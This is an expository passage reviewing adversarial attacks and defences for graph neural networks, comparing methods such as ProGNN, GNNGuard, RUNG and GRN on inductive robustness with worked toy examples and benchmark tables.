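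5. Repeat everything on several random splits. Report the clean and the robust accuracy with their spread, next to those of a GCN and an MLP.

Mujkanovic and colleagues also published their attacked graphs as a quick preliminary test. If a new defence fails on any of them, researchers know it isn't robust in the worst case without spending days designing an attack for it. Passing is weak evidence of robustness, because in 15 of 16 comparisons the attack built for a model did more damage than any attack built for another model. SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test if the collection had not included its own attacked graphs. The graphs also contain the test nodes from the start, so for inductive work they can only supplement the steps above.

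Several splits are necessary because the test sets are small. A test set with a tenth of Cora's nodes has at most 271. At an accuracy of 80%, the choice of test nodes alone gives a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is as large as some of the improvements that papers report.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training graph before training begins, the defender trains on the corrupted graph, and the new nodes arrive only afterwards. A strong attack then has to track how each edge affects the model throughout training, or at least reuse edges from a successful evasion attack.

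Gosch and colleagues' results for an undefended GCN on Cora-ML give a rough baseline for defences tested under such a procedure. With a budget of 10% and a limit on changes around each node, an adaptive attack lowers the GCN's accuracy on new nodes from 82.5% to 59.2%, about that of the MLP, which ignores all edges. Raising the budget to 25% lowers accuracy to 48.5%, and removing the limit around each node lowers it to 38.0%.

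## Which defences are tied to the training graph, and which can be run on a new one?

A GCN needs only suitable features to classify a node that arrives later, but a defence built on it may need more, such as a cleaned copy of the graph, which doesn't include the new node. For each defence, the important questions are what it keeps from training, what the defender has to compute when a node arrives, and what the defence gains from using the whole graph.

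Liu and colleagues claim that robust models built on the GCN can't handle unseen nodes, and they name four: RGCN, GCN-SVD, STABLE and Elastic GNN. They add that defenders must retrain such models whenever attackers slightly adjust their tactics, and they call their own model the first graph neural network that is both inductive and robust. Their claim about unseen nodes is doubtful for RGCN, which learns weight matrices that turn a node's features into a mean and a variance. Those matrices can be applied to a new node just as a GCN's can. The other three defences are harder to judge.

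### SVD-GCN and the low-rank copy

SVD-GCN (the same defence as GCN-SVD) gets its low-rank approximation from a singular value decomposition, which writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of patterns, ordered by strength. The defence keeps only the first $r$:

$$A \approx A_r = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each pattern $u_k v_k^\top$ roughly describes a region of the graph with many internal links, and $\sigma_k$ is the pattern's strength. The idea came from Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues designed to attack single nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues explain that Nettack's false edges mostly affect the weak patterns.

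The defender can add a row and a column to the adjacency matrix for a new node, decompose the matrix again, and use the GCN's existing weights. However, the approximation causes problems by changing the new node's edges.

Suppose a graph has two groups of ten accounts, and each account is linked to every member of its own group, including itself, and to no one in the other group. Two patterns describe this graph exactly. A new account then joins with one genuine link to a member of the first group and one false link to a member of the second. If the defender keeps the two old patterns and projects the new account's row of links onto them, the genuine link becomes ten links of weight 0.1, one to each member of the first group, and the false link becomes ten such links to the second group. Decomposing the enlarged matrix from scratch gives nearly the same result. Both methods preserve the false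 link exactly as much as the genuine one.

So SVD-GCN can run on a new node, but the whole graph doesn't help it much there. The patterns show which groups exist, not which group a newcomer belongs to, and the newcomer's own links are the only evidence about that. (Adaptive attacks had broken it even on nodes that were present in training.)

### ProGNN and the learned matrix

ProGNN treats the graph itself as something to learn. It looks for a matrix $S$ of edge weights and for GCN weights $\theta$ that together minimise

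$$\|A - S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \gamma\,\ell_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(S, X), y\right) + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}\left(X^\top \hat{L} X\right)$$

where $S$ must be symmetric with entries between 0 and 1. The first term keeps $S$ close to the graph that the defender received. The second keeps the total edge weight small, which removes edges. The third is the sum of the singular values of $S$ and favours a low rank, on the same theory as SVD-GCN. The fourth is the GCN's ordinary training loss, computed on $S$ instead of $A$. The last term, in which $\hat{L}$ is the normalised Laplacian of $S$, adds up the squared feature differences across all edges, so an edge between unlike nodes costs more than an edge between similar ones. ProGNN alternates between improving $\theta$ and improving $S$.

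On Cora, $S$ has 2,708 × 2,708 entries, about 7.3 million, or about half that if symmetric entries are counted once. The two-layer GCN has 92,160 weights, which are shared across all nodes, whereas each entry of $S$ belongs to a particular pair of nodes. Liu and colleagues have a point here, because a paper added to the graph after training has no row in $S$.

The GCN weights that ProGNN learned can still be used on new nodes. If the training graph was poisoned, they may even work better on those nodes than the weights an ordinary GCN would have learned from it. But ProGNN does not repair the new nodes' own edges unless the optimisation is run again on the enlarged graph.

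A cheaper option is to extend only part of the objective. Drop the rank term and the training loss, and ignore the degree normalisation. What remains splits into a separate small problem for each pair of nodes, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$S_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; A_{ij} - \frac{\alpha}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{4}\|x_i - x_j\|^2\right)$$

An existing edge loses weight in proportion to the squared difference between its two ends, and no new edges appear. In the five-number example, take $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. The two genuine links of the suspicious account, between scores of 1 and 1, keep a weight of 0.95. The two false ones, between 1 and −3, keep only 0.15. The weighted average is then

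$$\frac{1 + 2(0.95)(1) + 2(0.15)(-3)}{1 + 2(0.95) + 2(0.15)} = \frac{2.0}{3.2} = 0.625$$

and the model flags the account again. This is no longer ProGNN, of course. It is a rule for single edges, which anyone can apply to any edge in any graph. What ties ProGNN to its training graph is the rest: the low rank, which is a property of the matrix as a whole, and the labels, which a newcomer doesn't have.

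STABLE, the third defence on Liu and colleagues' list, also repairs the graph before classification, but it assesses edges by applying similarity thresholds to representations learned from features and structure. It extends to a new node only if the defender can compute that node's representation without retraining.

### Rules for one edge at a time

Jaccard-GCN is the simplest rule of this kind. For two papers with word lists $W_u$ and $W_v$, the Jaccard similarity is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that occur in either:

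$$J(u, v) = \frac{|W_u \cap W_v|}{|W_u \cup W_v|}$$

The defence removes every edge between nodes whose similarity is below a threshold, then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. Suppose each paper has 20 listed words and the threshold is 0.05. Two papers with one word in common have a similarity of 1/39 (0.026) and lose their edge, while two papers with two words in common have a similarity of 2/38 (0.053) and keep it. The defender stores only the threshold. When a new paper arrives, the defender compares its word list with those of the papers it cites and removes the links that fall below the threshold. This check doesn't use the rest of the graph, although the defender may have used it to choose the threshold.

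GNNGuard moves the comparison inside the network. At each layer it computes the cosine similarity between the current representations of two linked nodes,

$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\|h_u\|\,\|h_v\|}$$

and uses the result, after dropping low values and rescaling the others, as the weight of the edge. It also carries part of each layer's edge weights over to the next, so that they don't jump about. This too needs only the two nodes at the ends of an edge and their representations, which the network computes for a newcomer as for any other node.

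A rule based on similarity works only as well as the features it compares. In the classic experiments, a paper's features record which words occur in it, and two papers on the same topic may share few words. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, compared several ways of turning text into numbers on graphs whose nodes carry text, such as abstracts, product descriptions or user profiles. They withheld the test nodes from training and then changed 20% of the edges. With word counts as features, GNNGuard's accuracy on Cora fell from 82.3% to 67.2%. With vectors from RoBERTa, a language model trained on ordinary text, it stayed at 83.6%.

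Even with better features, the threshold is hard to choose. On Photo, a graph of camera products, a threshold on the RoBERTa vectors that removes 80% of the edges between classes also removes about 60% of the edges within a class. GNNGuard's threshold is tuned on clean validation data, where cutting edges mostly does harm, so it tends to be too lenient under attack.

Lei and colleagues therefore propose Guardual, which uses two thresholds. For any threshold, let $P_{\text{keep}}$ be the share of within-class edges kept and $P_{\text{cut}}$ the share of between-class edges removed. Training uses the threshold that maximises $0.7 P_{\text{keep}} + 0.3 P_{\text{cut}}$, and classification afterwards uses the one that maximises $0.5 P_{\text{keep}} + 0.5 P_{\text{cut}}$. The training and classification thresholds are 0.250 and 0.503 on Cora, and 0 and 0.476 on Photo.

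This suits a model that trains on trusted data and then meets new nodes with suspicious edges. On Photo, Guardual raised accuracy after the attack from GNNGuard's 63.0% to 73.8%, but lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 79.8%. An undefended GCN reached 86.5% on clean data. Both shares depend on the classes at the two ends of each edge, so in practice a defender can estimate them only from labelled nodes and must assume that the new nodes' edges are similar.

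### Outvoting the false neighbours

The remaining defences are propagation-based. They keep all the edges but change how a node combines information from its neighbours, smoothing features or predictions along the edges so that a single false edge has less effect.

In the five-number example, the suspicious account passed as honest because the mean of 1, 1, 1, −3 and −3 is −0.6. The median is 1, so a model that uses it flags the account. The median would still be 1 however respectable the two businesses were, even if they scored −300 instead of −3.

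But a median depends on how many values lie on each side, so enough false edges can shift it. With a third false edge there are three values on each side, the median falls halfway between 1 and −3, at −1, and the account gets through. With a fourth it drops to −3. An account with $d$ genuine links has $d + 1$ honest values including its own, so $d + 1$ false edges are enough for a tie. That means 101 false payments for an account with a hundred genuine partners, but only two for a new account with one. New nodes often have few links, so this weakness matters more for them than for established nodes.

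Soft-Median-GDC is built on this idea. An exact median is awkward to train through, so the Soft Median takes a weighted mean in which the weights fall off with distance from the median $\bar{h}$, computed separately for each of the $d$ coordinates:

$$\text{SoftMedian}(v) = \sum_u w_u h_u, \qquad w_u = \frac{\exp\left(-\|h_u - \bar{h}\| / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}{\sum_{u'} \exp\left(-\|h_{u'} - \bar{h}\| / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}$$

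The temperature $T$ sets how strict it is. With $T = 1$, the two businesses each lie at a distance of 4 from the median and get about 2% of the weight that an honest value gets. The result is 0.95. A very high temperature brings back the ordinary mean of −0.6, and a very low one gives 1. (The full version also multiplies these weights by the weights of the edges.)

The GDC in the name stands for graph diffusion convolution, and it deals with nodes that have too few neighbours for a useful median. Before taking the median, the defence replaces the adjacency matrix with a personalised PageRank matrix,

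$$\Pi = p\left(I - (1-p)\hat{A}\right)^{-1} = p\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-p)^k \hat{A}^k$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $p$ is the chance that a random walk jumps back to its starting node. With $p = 0.2$, the node itself gets a factor of 0.2, walks of one step get 0.16 and walks of two steps 0.128. Lei and colleagues keep the 64 strongest connections of each node. An account with two partners thus gets to count its partners' partners as well. So do the false neighbours, however, whose own contacts now join the vote, which means diffusion is no cure for a neighbourhood that the attacker dominates.

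When a new node arrives, the defender recomputes the diffusion with that node included and takes the medians. The defender keeps only the usual weight matrices and a few settings from training.

### Elastic GNN and RUNG

Elastic GNN reaches something like a median by a different route. An ordinary neural network first makes an estimate $f_i^{(0)}$ for each node from that node's features alone. The defence then looks for smoothed estimates $f_i$ that minimise

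$$\lambda_1 \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \left\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|_1 + \frac{\lambda_2}{2} \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \left\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left\|f_i - f_i^{(0)}\right\|_2^2$$

The last term holds each node near its own estimate, and the other two pull linked nodes together. The $\ell_2$ term squares the differences, so a very different neighbour pulls very strongly. The $\ell_1$ term adds up absolute differences, so a neighbour's pull stays the same however different it is.

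The five numbers show the difference. Hold the neighbours fixed, ignore the degrees, and look for the value $f$ of the suspicious account. With $\lambda_2 = 1$ and no $\ell_1$ term, the answer is the plain mean, −0.6. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and no $\ell_2$ term, $f$ minimises

$$2|f - 1| + 2|f + 3| + \tfrac{1}{2}(f - 1)^2$$

and the answer is 1. The two genuine partners pull up exactly as hard as the two businesses pull down, and the account's own score settles it. A third false edge upsets the balance and $f$ falls to 0, right on the decision boundary. A fourth takes it to −1.

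*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, which introduced RUNG, identifies this drift as the weakness of $\ell_1$ methods. Each false edge adds its constant pull, so the error grows with the attacker's budget. RUNG replaces the penalty with one that goes flat:

$$\min_F \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \rho_\gamma\left(\left\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|_2\right) + \lambda \sum_i \left\|f_i - f_i^{(0)}\right\|_2^2, \qquad \rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & y < \gamma \\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & y \ge \gamma \end{cases}$$

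For small differences, $\rho_\gamma$ behaves much like the $\ell_1$ penalty. From $\gamma$ upwards it is constant, so its slope is zero and a neighbour that differs by $\gamma$ or more has no influence. In each round, the solver gives an edge with difference $y$ the weight $\max(0, \frac{1}{2y} - \frac{1}{2\gamma})$, so in effect it filters the edges anew every time.

With $\gamma = 3$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, the businesses at a distance of 4 are excluded, so the account stays at 1 whether there are two of them or four. The table compares the methods on the same account.

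| False edges to scores of −3 | Mean | Median | $\ell_1$ smoothing | RUNG's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −1.3 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

The apparently unbeatable results in RUNG's column depend on where the solver starts. It starts at the account's own score, so a newcomer with false features starts in the wrong place. An attacker who knows $\gamma$ can also link to accounts with a score of −1, which differ by only 2. Each then has a third of the full influence, so the attacker needs seven of them to overcome the two genuine partners. RUNG is still much more robust than the mean, which reaches the boundary with three.

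Elastic GNN and RUNG, like ProGNN, solve an optimisation problem over the whole graph. ProGNN solves for a matrix during training and then depends on it, whereas Elastic GNN and RUNG solve for the smoothed estimates each time they classify. These two methods learn only the weights of the network that produces $f_i^{(0)}$ from a node's own features. When a new node arrives, the defender runs that network on it and repeats the smoothing on the current graph.

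### Does the claim about unseen nodes hold?

| Defence | What it keeps, besides ordinary weights | What a new node requires | What it gains from the whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-GCN | A low-rank matrix | A new decomposition, or a projection onto the old patterns | Knowledge of which groups exist |
| ProGNN | One edge weight for each pair of nodes | A new optimisation | A repaired training graph |
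| Jaccard-GCN | A threshold | Comparing the node with its neighbours | Help in choosing the threshold |
| GNNGuard | A threshold | Comparing representations at each layer | Help in choosing the threshold |
| Soft-Median-GDC | A few settings | New diffusion weights and medians | More neighbours for each median |
| Elastic GNN, RUNG | A few settings | Repeating the smoothing | Estimates from several steps away |

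Among the defences Liu and colleagues name, the claim is closest to true for GCN-SVD and possibly STABLE. It fits ProGNN, which they don't name, even better. It is wrong about RGCN and Elastic GNN, both of which Lei and colleagues trained with the test nodes removed. When the nodes were put back, RGCN correctly classified 87.7% of those on Cora and Elastic GNN 88.3%, about as many as a plain GCN.

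The claim about retraining doesn't hold in general either, because a defender facing a new tactic can adjust GNNGuard's threshold or RUNG's $\gamma$ without changing the weights. Guardual does this between training and use.

A defence that can run on a new node may still not protect it. In the same experiment, changing 20% of the edges lowered Elastic GNN to 74.9%, against 73.3% for the GCN. Liu and colleagues therefore raised the wrong objection to Elastic GNN, which runs on unseen nodes but hardly protects them, at least with these features and against this attack. The kind of drift shown in the table above may be part of the reason, since RUNG, whose penalty levels off, lost less than half a percentage point.

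### When neighbours are not alike

Nearly all of these designs assume that linked nodes tend to share a class. Researchers call a graph with this property homophilic or assortative. In such a graph, an edge between unlike nodes is suspicious, and most of a node's neighbours are good evidence about it.

Median aggregation can easily fail in a payment network, because an account that a fraudster uses to collect money deals mostly with victims, who are honest. Suppose the account's own score is 1 and its three victims each score −1. The mean of the four scores is −0.5 and the median is −1, so the account passes as honest without any attack, and the median is further off than the mean. A similarity filter does better here because it cuts all three links and leaves only the account's own score, but the graph then contributes nothing, as happened with GNNGuard on Chameleon.

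Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *GJDNet* that attacks add edges between unlike nodes in graphs where neighbours are mostly alike, and between similar nodes in graphs where neighbours are mostly unlike. On the second kind of graph, a filter that removes edges between unlike nodes would delete the genuine edges and keep the false ones.

Their own model, GJDNet, is designed to avoid a fixed assumption. It projects each node's features into several smaller spaces, each meant to capture a different reason why two nodes might be linked, and compares neighbours separately in each space. A neighbour that looks false in one space then affects only that part of the representation. Within each neighbourhood, GJDNet checks whether a few extreme values skew the similarities, and suppresses those extremes, whether high or low. The projections are matrices with one row per feature, so they can be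 applied to a new node. Cui and colleagues report strong robustness on both kinds of graph.

An odd result in the study by Lei and colleagues also shows how much depends on the assumption. One of their poisoning attacks uses the true labels to delete edges within classes and add edges between them. On Instagram, a graph of users with two classes, this attack raised EvenNet's accuracy from 67.1% to 81.1%. EvenNet ignores direct neighbours and uses nodes at even distances, such as two steps away. When most added edges cross between two classes, two steps lead back to the node's own class. The attack therefore probably encoded the labels in the graph's edges, and EvenNet could use them. The accuracy of the GCN, which relies on neighbours being alike, fell from 66.7% to 63.9%.

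Features can also be similar for reasons unrelated to the class. On Reddit, where the task is to classify users by how much engagement they get, GNNGuard classified 58.6% of new nodes correctly before any attack, compared with 67.8% for the GCN. Presumably two users can write about the same things and differ greatly in popularity, so cutting the links between dissimilar users removes useful evidence.

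### Text changes against edge changes

All the defences described so far deal with false edges, and most of them rely on the node features to do so. Lei and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker changes the features instead. They compared graph neural networks, their defended versions and large language models on ten graphs of papers, web pages, users and products. They tested evasion attacks in the inductive setting and poisoning attacks in the transductive one, following Gosch and colleagues.

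The inductive tests used 60% of the nodes for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The edge attack changed 20% of the edges. The text attack used GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, to rewrite the texts of 40% of the test nodes so that each text would fit neither its node's class nor, if possible, the classes of the node's neighbours. The table gives accuracy on new nodes, using RoBERTa features. WikiCS is a graph of Wikipedia articles on computer science.

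| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, edges changed | Cora, texts changed | WikiCS, clean | WikiCS, edges changed | WikiCS, texts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 84.9% | 31.5% | 73.3% |
| Elastic GNN | 88.3% | 74.9% | 78.9% | 85.5% | 57.8% | 56.1% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 85.4% | 80.0% | 66.0% | 83.5% | 81.4% | 51.5% |
| GNNGuard | 83.6% | 83.6% | 51.9% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 47.1% |
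| RUNG | 84.9% | 84.6% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 82.7% | 48.1% |

The ranking of graph neural networks nearly reverses between edge attacks and text attacks. Averaged over the datasets, GNNGuard and RUNG were among the best against edge changes but were the two worst against text changes, where the undefended GCN did best.

A paper with a false text no longer resembles the papers it cites, so GNNGuard cuts the genuine links and leaves only the false text. The GCN averages the false text with the genuine texts of its neighbours, which often outweigh it. GNNGuard's result on Cora is close to what a model with no edges would get. If GNNGuard classified 83.6% of the untouched test nodes correctly and none of the rewritten ones, its accuracy would be 0.6 × 83.6%, or 50.2%, and the measured figure is 51.9%. The edge attack also left its accuracy on Cora unchanged to two decimal places. Both results suggest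 that GNNGuard was making very little use of Cora's edges even before the attacks, which would also explain why its clean accuracy is four points below the GCN's.

LLaGA is a large language model that receives a node's neighbourhood as vectors. Comparing its scores with and without a similarity filter isolates the filter's effect. On Cora, adding the filter raised the score after the edge attack from 75.2% to 81.9%, but lowered the score after the text attack from 81.7% to 52.2%.

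The threat from either attack depends on the graph. On PubMed, a graph of medical papers, a language model that Lei and colleagues fine-tuned for the task scored 95.0% from a node's own text and 95.1% with its neighbours' texts added. On Computer, a graph of electronics products, adding the neighbours' texts raised its score from 77.2% to 89.7%. Accordingly, the edge attack lowered the GCN's score by 6 points on PubMed and 34 on Computer.

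These figures for edge changes somewhat overstate how well the filters work, because Lei and colleagues prepared the attack on an undefended GCN with word counts as features. In a separate test, an attacker who added only edges near GNNGuard's threshold did more damage to it. The text figures don't need the same caution, since even an attack that wasn't aimed specifically at GNNGuard reduced its performance to about half.

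The results differed in the transductive tests, which used 10% of the nodes for training and 80% for testing. The attacker changed edges before training (30% of them according to the paper's main text, 20% according to its tables) or rewrote the texts of 80% of the training nodes. These are the results on Cora, again with RoBERTa features.

| Model | Clean | Edges poisoned | Texts poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
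| GCN | 84.0% | 69.6% | 84.3% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 83.5% | 69.8% | 82.4% |
| ProGNN | 83.6% | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| GNNGuard | 83.2% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| Elastic GNN | 84.9% | 75.0% | 85.3% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 83.6% | 78.0% | 83.3% |
| RUNG | 83.4% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

The trade-off almost disappears in the transductive tests, where RUNG gained nearly 10 points over the GCN on poisoned edges and lost less than one on poisoned texts. This is mostly because the attacker rewrote different texts. In both settings the attacker rewrote the texts of about 8% of all nodes. In the inductive tests these were the nodes the model had to classify, but in the transductive tests they were training nodes, so every test node kept its true text. The second table therefore doesn't show how well a defence handles a new node with a false text. Even with true texts on the test nodes, GNNGuard's accuracy on Citeseer fell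 from 73.8% to 18.0% under poisoned texts, which is about what random guessing gives with six classes.

There is reason to doubt ProGNN's perfect score. Its accuracy on Cora and the spread over the three runs were the same to two decimal places before and after poisoning. That is hard to believe for a model that learns its matrix from the poisoned graph, unless the learned matrix had lost almost all its influence or someone copied a number. ProGNN also finished only on Cora and Citeseer, the two smallest graphs. Lei and colleagues tested it and Jaccard-GCN only in the transductive setting, although the Jaccard rule could have run unchanged on new nodes.

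To avoid the trade-off, Lei and colleagues built SFT-auto, a fine-tuned language model that first identifies the kind of attack. Its training data include nodes labelled "text_attacked", whose text comes from another class, and nodes with no text, which it must classify from their neighbours. If the model classifies a node's text as altered, it ignores that text and relies on the neighbours. If a node instead has a cosine similarity below 0.5 to more than half of its neighbours, the model keeps the text and drops the dissimilar neighbours. On new nodes in WikiCS, SFT-auto scored 84.1% after the edge attack and 77.8% after the text attack, a better balance than any model in the first table. On Cora it scored 82.6% and 76.8%, and the plain GCN still did better against the text attack there.

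SFT-auto stores nothing about particular nodes, so it can run on any new one. However, it requires a language model with seven billion parameters, and on clean Cora it was 5 points less accurate than the same language model without the detection step. A version with a GCN in place of the language model was far worse at detecting altered texts. The test also favoured SFT-auto, because the attack replaced texts with ones from the wrong class, which is exactly what SFT-auto had been trained to recognise. A fraudster who changes a profile only slightly, or who makes it match the accounts he pays, would leave SFT-auto much less evidence to use.

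## Can robustness be built into a model that reads only a node's surroundings?

GraphSAGE needs only a small part of the graph to classify a new node, but it averages all the neighbours it finds there, including false ones. A robust model of this type would still use only the neighbourhood but treat the neighbours differently. Liu and colleagues designed the Graph Resonance-fostering Network (GRN) to do this, and they call it the first model to be both inductive and robust. GRN can run on any new node with suitable features. It is much less certain that GRN protects that node, because the theory behind it has gaps and the main experiment probably gave it more labels than the models it was compared with.

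### How GRN represents a node

GRN first builds a weighted subgraph around each node. It adds 8 to the weight of each edge between the node and a direct neighbour, 2 to each edge on a two-step walk from the node, and 1 to each edge between two of the node's neighbours. The node's own edges also lie on two-step walks, so they get 8 + 2 = 10. Edges between two neighbours get 1 + 2 = 3, and edges from a neighbour to a node two steps away get 2.

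GRN then works out what each edge carries. It deletes the edge between nodes $j$ and $k$, runs the layer again, and compares the outputs of $j$ and $k$ with the originals. The average of the two differences is the edge signal. Repeating the layer for every edge would be slow, but Liu and colleagues prove that a single matrix multiplication is enough. Deleting the edge only takes $k$'s transformed features out of $j$'s sum, and $j$'s out of $k$'s. The edge signal is therefore

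$$e_{jk}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{2}\left(z_j^{(l-1)} + z_k^{(l-1)}\right)W^{(l-1)}$$

which is the average of the transformed features at the two ends. At the first layer nothing has yet travelled along the edges, so GRN uses tiny random numbers instead.

The layer itself stacks node signals and edge signals, multiplies them by the learned weights and takes the mean:

$$z_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\text{MEAN}\left(\text{CONCAT}\left(A_{G_i}Z_{G_i}^{(l)},\; E_{G_i}^{(l)}\right)W^{(l)}\right)\right)$$

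Here $A_{G_i}$ holds the edge weights of the subgraph around node $i$, $Z_{G_i}$ has one row for each node in it, and $E_{G_i}$ has one row for each edge. As in GraphSAGE, the size of $W^{(l)}$ doesn't depend on the number of nodes. Each of GRN's three layers reads two steps out, so a prediction can depend on nodes six steps away. In a graph as small as Cora, the nodes within six steps presumably make up a large part of the whole.

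The formula becomes easier to judge after some rearranging. Each edge adds its weight times one end's features to the row of the other end, so the mean inside the layer, before the multiplication by $W^{(l)}$, equals

$$\frac{1}{n_i + m_i}\sum_{(j,k) \in G_i}\left[w_{jk}\left(z_j^{(l)} + z_k^{(l)}\right) + e_{jk}^{(l)}\right]$$

for a subgraph with $n_i$ nodes and $m_i$ edges. GNNGuard compares the two ends of an edge and RUNG limits how far a very different neighbour can pull. GRN does neither. A false edge attached to the node gets a weight of 10, exactly like a genuine one.

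### One false edge to a busy node

The suspicious account and its two genuine partners each have score 1, and the two businesses each have score −3. In GRN's first layer alone, where the edge signals are practically zero, and with the learned weight set to 1, each genuine partner contributes 10 × (1 + 1) = 20 and each business contributes 10 × (1 − 3) = −20. The total is 0, which is on the decision boundary. This is slightly better than the −0.6 from GraphSAGE's averaging variant, because the account's own score counts once for every edge.

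But real businesses have other customers. Suppose the owner pays one business, which has ten other customers with a score of −1 each. The links between the business and those customers become part of the account's subgraph. Each link has a weight of 2 and contributes 2 × (−3 − 1) = −8. The total is 40 − 20 − 80 = −60, so the account passes as honest after a single false payment. The averaging variant would have ended at 0.

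Training and further layers could change this outcome, so the example doesn't prove that GRN is easy to fool. It does suggest that an attacker who knows the model would start by linking the target to nodes with many links.

### The resonance argument

Liu and colleagues arrive at the weights by comparing the nodes' features to a wave signal and the edges to the medium that carries it. They argue that in a GCN trained on a clean graph, the two settle into a natural match, or resonance, which false edges disturb. A model that strengthens the resonance should therefore resist false edges.

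Their first theorem equates the layers of a GCN with a wave equation on the graph. The proof leaves the choice of a matrix open at every step, then adds the non-linear functions and makes the matrices trainable. With this much freedom, the result unsurprisingly has the form of a GCN, and the theorem does not address robustness.

They then define the resonance intensity of node $i$ as

$$R_i = \bar{z}_i T_i + 2p_i + 8d_i$$

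where $\bar{z}_i$ is the sum of the node's features, $T_i$ the number of edges among its neighbours, $p_i$ the number of two-step walks that start at the node, and $d_i$ its number of links. According to the second theorem, a GCN computes this quantity by itself after three layers.

The derivation uses the sigmoid function $S(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which is close to $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{x}{4}$ when $x$ is near zero. Apply this approximation in three successive layers, without learned weights, self-links or degree normalisation, and write $\bar{z}$ for the column of feature sums and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones. The result is

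$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{8}A\mathbf{1} + \frac{1}{32}A^2\mathbf{1} + \frac{1}{64}A^3\bar{z}$$

Multiplying by 64 and subtracting 32 gives $8A\mathbf{1} + 2A^2\mathbf{1} + A^3\bar{z}$. The first term is eight times the number of links, and the second is twice the number of two-step walks. The weights 8, 2 and 1 come from the slope of the sigmoid at zero, and a GCN with a different non-linear function would give different weights.

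The approximation is also poor for this purpose. If the features are nonnegative, every signal after the first layer is at least ½, so a node with ten links receives a sum of at least 5. The approximation then gives at least 1.75, but a sigmoid never exceeds 1. The last term also doesn't match the definition, because $A^3\bar{z}$ adds up the features at the end of every three-step walk, while $\bar{z}_i T_i$ covers only walks that return to the node. The proof replaces one with the other without justification.

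Even if the theorem held, a high resonance intensity wouldn't mean that a node is safe. Suppose the suspicious account's partners have dealt with nobody else. The account has two links and two two-step walks (out to a partner and back), so its intensity is 4 + 16 = 20. After the two false payments it has four of each, and its intensity doubles to 8 + 32 = 40, although attacks are supposed to disrupt this quantity.

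Liu and colleagues also offer some experimental support. They tracked the resonance intensity and the outputs of a five-layer GCN during training and found the closest match three layers apart. However, they standardised both series over the training epochs, and the intensity computed from the input features doesn't change between epochs, so the match is hard to interpret. They also found that an ordinary GCN was more accurate under attack when given a graph reweighted with the 1, 2 and 8 scheme, but they describe the improvement as marginal.

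A more interesting experiment tested depth by attacking GCNs with one to ten layers, using three attacks on four graphs and training a separate surrogate for each GCN. Attack success dropped sharply at three layers and hardly changed after that. This deserves a follow-up, though the drop could have causes unrelated to waves. Metattack also remained effective on Cora and Citeseer, where its plotted success rates are all around 65% or higher.

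### A ceiling on the attacker's cost

The third theorem concerns how many forward passes an attacker may have to compute in order to change $r$ edges under a GCN with $K$ layers:

$$\text{Cost} \le \begin{cases} \dbinom{n}{r} & K < 3 \\[10pt] (K-1)\dbinom{n^{K-1}/2}{r} & K \ge 3 \end{cases}$$

Liu and colleagues set $n$ to 5,429, the number of links in Cora, and $r$ to 54, about 1% of them. They conclude that a three-layer GCN gives the attacker a vast search space.

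This doesn't follow, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the attacker's work, and a high upper bound doesn't show that an attack is hard. With these numbers the bound is about $10^{130}$ combinations for two layers and $10^{316}$ for three. Even $10^{130}$ is far too many to try, yet researchers break the two-layer GCN more often than any other model, using attacks that follow gradients and never enumerate the combinations.

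It is also odd for the search space to depend on depth, because the attacker chooses which node pairs to link or unlink from the same set whether the model has two layers or ten. In Cora, that set contains about 3.7 million pairs.

### Results on attacked graphs

For their main test, Liu and colleagues used Metattack, a poisoning attack that estimates how changes to the graph would affect a model trained on it. They prepared the attack on a standard two-layer GCN and averaged ten runs. They trained GRN on 20%, 40% or 60% of the data, which they call "seen". The table gives accuracy after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. Polblogs is a graph of political blogs whose nodes have no features.

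| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGCN | 59.3% | 63.2% | 71.3% | 58.0% |
| SVD-GCN | 56.7% | 58.0% | 73.6% | 55.3% |
| ProGNN | 64.7% | 55.8% | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 73.5% | 67.2% | 73.4% | 70.5% |
| Elastic GNN | 69.8% | 65.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| GRN, 20% seen | 73.8% | 71.1% | 75.0% | 82.0% |
| GRN, 40% seen | 74.1% | 72.7% | 76.9% | 82.0% |
| GRN, 60% seen | 74.8% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 81.6% |

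GRN looks best on Polblogs, where it leads by about six points regardless of how much of the data is seen. On Cora with 20% seen, it leads Jaccard-GCN by 0.3 points, well within the 1.9-point spread between runs. On clean PubMed with 20% seen, it scored only 80.3%, compared with 85.9% for Elastic GNN, and it overtook Elastic GNN only when 60% was seen.

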